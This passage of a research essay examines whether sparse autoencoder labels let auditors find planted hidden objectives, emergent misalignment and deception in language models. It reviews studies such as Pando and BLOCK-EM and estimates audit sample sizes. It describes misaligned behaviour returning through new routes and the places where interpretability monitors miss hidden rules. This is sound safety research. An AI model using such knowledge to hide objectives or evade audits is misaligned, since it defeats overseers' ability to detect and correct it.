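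Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from a list of ten attributes. Each copy followed its own hidden rule based on one to four of the attributes. A useful tool should score the attributes in the rule higher than the others. Gradient methods, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the answer, separated used from unused attributes with an AUC above 0.79. Scores based on Gemma Scope latents whose descriptions mentioned an attribute had an AUC of about 0.50, which is chance.

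The labelled latents thus showed what was in the prompt but not what the model did with it, which is what an auditor needs to know. But Zhong and colleagues didn't show that the rules were in the remainder. A rule could be in the unlabelled latents or the error, or only in the weights that connect features, as in Smith's example of a chess player's knowledge of how knights move. The models are public, so anyone could score the unlabelled latents and the error in the same way.

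Labelled latents did better at finding unintended side effects. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary on a model before and after its knowledge about weapons of mass destruction was removed. They used the labels of the latents that changed to predict which exam subjects the model had become worse at. They report accuracies above 90% on three models, compared with 47% for random guesses. The method was much less accurate for the harmful behaviour that can follow training on insecure code, where they reported 50% and 68%. Nobody had planted these effects directly, so they are a more natural test than a secret word.

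### How far planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Every audit of a planted behaviour assumes that behaviours that arise on their own look similar. There are good reasons to doubt this, but they don't all imply the same kind of difference.

Planted behaviours can be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 fine-tuned models, including ones with false beliefs and secret words. The average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's was often sufficient to reveal the behaviour, even on unrelated text, because training had left the topic active whatever the input. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem with an early version of their secret-word model, which made interpretability tools look much more effective than they were. They fixed it by mixing ten times as much unrelated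 chat data into the training set.

Mixing in other data does not reliably solve the problem. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, researchers used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk mostly showed it about equally often. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data sometimes made a quirk harder to find and sometimes easier. Teaching the quirk to a different model through examples of the first model's answers had a much larger effect. For quirks taught this way, activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words, were right 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the others. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the main results exclude them.

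Training can also damage a model in ways that make its behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models. These models reached only 47% of the original model's score on a test of whether their reasoning still resembled the original's. Retraining them with a gentler method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, restored much of the lost quality. The models whose general abilities recovered most were also the ones whose rules became easier to find with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation directly into token scores. Some of Pando's negative results may therefore reflect damaged models, although this evidence comes from the logit lens, not SAEs.

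Wang and colleagues recommend checking, before using a model in an audit, that it shows the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and produces text and activations that resemble the original model's. If it fails, they suggest averaging its weights with the original's, which weakens the behaviour somewhat but repairs some of the damage.

Even when a model passes these checks, researchers planted its objective deliberately and late in training. Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that arise naturally to be spread more widely through a model. An objective spread over many weak features would be more likely to fall below an SAE's thresholds and end up in the reconstruction error. Success with planted behaviours therefore probably overstates how much a dictionary's labels would reveal about natural ones.

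### Blocking the known route

An inventory might list only some of the latents behind a bad behaviour. One way to find out is to block the known ones and see whether the behaviour returns.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer starts behaving badly in general. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice and used an SAE at layer 20 to compare it with the original model. From the latents whose activity had changed most, they selected those that controlled the behaviour in both directions. Pushing the original model along such a latent made it misaligned, and pushing the misaligned model the other way made it behave better. This left 20 of more than 60,000 latents.

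They then trained the original model on the bad advice again, with an added penalty on those latents:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of latent $k$ in the model during training, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in an unchanged copy. The set $K^+$ contains the latents whose activity rises with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those whose activity falls with it. The penalty is zero unless a latent's activity moves in the direction associated with misalignment.

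Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze every layer after the 20th, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with hardly any loss of coherence. Penalising the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad training data, such as bad legal advice and insecure code. As controls, they penalised random latents and the latents that had changed most, but neither set worked as well as the selected latents.

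With longer training, the misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered whether later layers had learned to work around the block, but the misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen. It disappeared when they replaced the layer-20 activations with the original model's during generation, so the new route must have passed through that layer. The latents could also have changed meaning during training. The SAE still reconstructed activations well, which is weak evidence against this.

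They then repeated their search and found new latents at layer 20 that could control the behaviour. Blocking the old and new latents together kept misalignment consistently lower. This suggests that at least part of the new route ran through latents that were in the dictionary from the start, so the list of 20 was incomplete even if the dictionary wasn't. To help tell the two readings apart, they would also need to report whether the new latents had accurate labels and whether any of the returning misalignment depended on the reconstruction error, which is possible even when average reconstruction is good.

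Training against the penalty may also have created the new route, since giving bad advice in a way the penalty didn't cover would lower the loss. Ordinary training doesn't create this pressure. Researchers could check whether the later latents already affected behaviour in the first misaligned model. If they did not, BLOCK-EM is more of a warning to people who train models against an inventory than to people who only inspect one.

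### Resolving the remainder with a wider dictionary

If the remainder is structural, a wider dictionary should split it into latents for position, grammar and output confidence, or into finer versions of latents that already have labels. If it reflects hidden computation, some of the new latents could represent content the smaller dictionary lacked, and a few of these could affect behaviour that matters for safety.

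Part of this test needs no new training, because Gemma Scope already has dictionaries of several widths for some layers. For each unlabelled latent in a narrow dictionary, a researcher could find the latents in a wide dictionary that are active on the same tokens. They could also find which of the wide dictionary's latents account for its lower error. The comparison needs a second narrow dictionary with different random starting weights, since two dictionaries of equal width can disagree about more than half of their latents. If the second narrow dictionary explains the first one's remainder as well as the wide one does, the extra width isn't responsible.

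The earlier findings suggest a mixed result. As the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet grew, they both split old latents and gained new ones. Retraining SAEs without the dense directions suggests that some dense latents would reappear at any width. In the fit for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, widening the dictionary from 16,384 latents to a million leaves about 70% of the error.

The latents that do emerge may not be the model's own variables. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. To calibrate the test, a researcher could hide a known rare feature in data like this and check whether a wider dictionary recovers it from the remainder.

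### How much an auditor would have to read

The simplest way to examine unlabelled latents is to have people study a random sample. Gemma Scope's narrowest dictionaries for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 latents in each of 26 layers, or 425,984 in total. If 2% of them were unlabelled, there would be about 8,520 to sample from.

If a share $q$ of these latents is dangerous, a random sample of $n$ contains none of the dangerous ones with a probability of about $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible after a clean sample, at 95% confidence:

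$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For a sample of 300, $q$ is about 1%, so up to 85 of the 8,520 latents could still be dangerous. That result would be good evidence that the remainder is *mostly* harmless, but poor evidence that it contains no dangerous latents. To have a 95% chance of including one particular latent, the auditor must read 8,094 of them, or 95%.

The 2% is an assumption. If the share were instead 10%, as it was under Llama Scope's lenient standard, there would be about 42,600 unlabelled latents, and more than 400 of them could be dangerous even if a sample of 300 contained none.

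These figures don't cover the error. They also assume that the auditor recognises every dangerous latent they read, which is optimistic for latents that automated labelling has already failed to explain. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the limit after 300 clean readings doubles to about 170, and even reading all 8,520 would leave a 50% chance of missing a single dangerous latent.

Choosing latents by their effects would be much more efficient. Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed only 20 latents to suppress most of the misalignment. But they could find those latents because they had a misaligned model to compare with the original, and an auditor who doesn't know what the danger is doesn't have one.

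The same formula limits what audits of planted behaviours can show. An audit that finds 10 out of 10 could still have a miss rate of up to 26%, and it would have to find 59 out of 59 to bring that limit below 5%. AuditBench has 56 models, but they share 14 behaviours. If those 14 are the independent cases, even a perfect score would allow a miss rate of up to 19%, and the best tool scored far below that.

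### Possible results and what they would support

| Result | Reading it supports | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the unlabelled latents reduces lying only as much as it harms ordinary answers | Structural | Later layers compensated for the loss |
| Removing them changes lying far more than ordinary answers, and more than matched random removals do | Hidden-computation | The random latents were a poor match |
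| A probe on the reconstruction detects deception as well as one on the full activation, even on unfamiliar prompts | Structural, for the kind of deception tested | The examples contained a reflex, not strategic deception |
| Adding the error improves a probe that already has the reconstruction, but only for safety-related properties | Hidden-computation | The error corrects the strength of latents the dictionary already has |
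| Planted objectives appear in accurately labelled latents | Structural | Planted objectives are easier to find than natural ones |
| Planted objectives appear only in unlabelled latents or the error | Hidden-computation | Nobody updated the SAE after planting the objective |
| A planted objective changes behaviour, but no part of the activation reveals it | Neither; completeness may be the wrong standard | The probes were too weak |
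| A blocked behaviour returns through other labelled latents | Neither; the list of blocked latents was too short | Training created the new route |
| A blocked behaviour returns through the error, by a route that existed before the blocking | Hidden-computation | The blocked latents captured only part of their own features |
| A wider dictionary turns the remainder into latents for position, grammar and confidence | Structural, for the part that it resolves | Rare features are still missing |
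| A wider dictionary turns part of the remainder into latents that affect deception | Hidden-computation | The new latents are finer versions of labelled ones |
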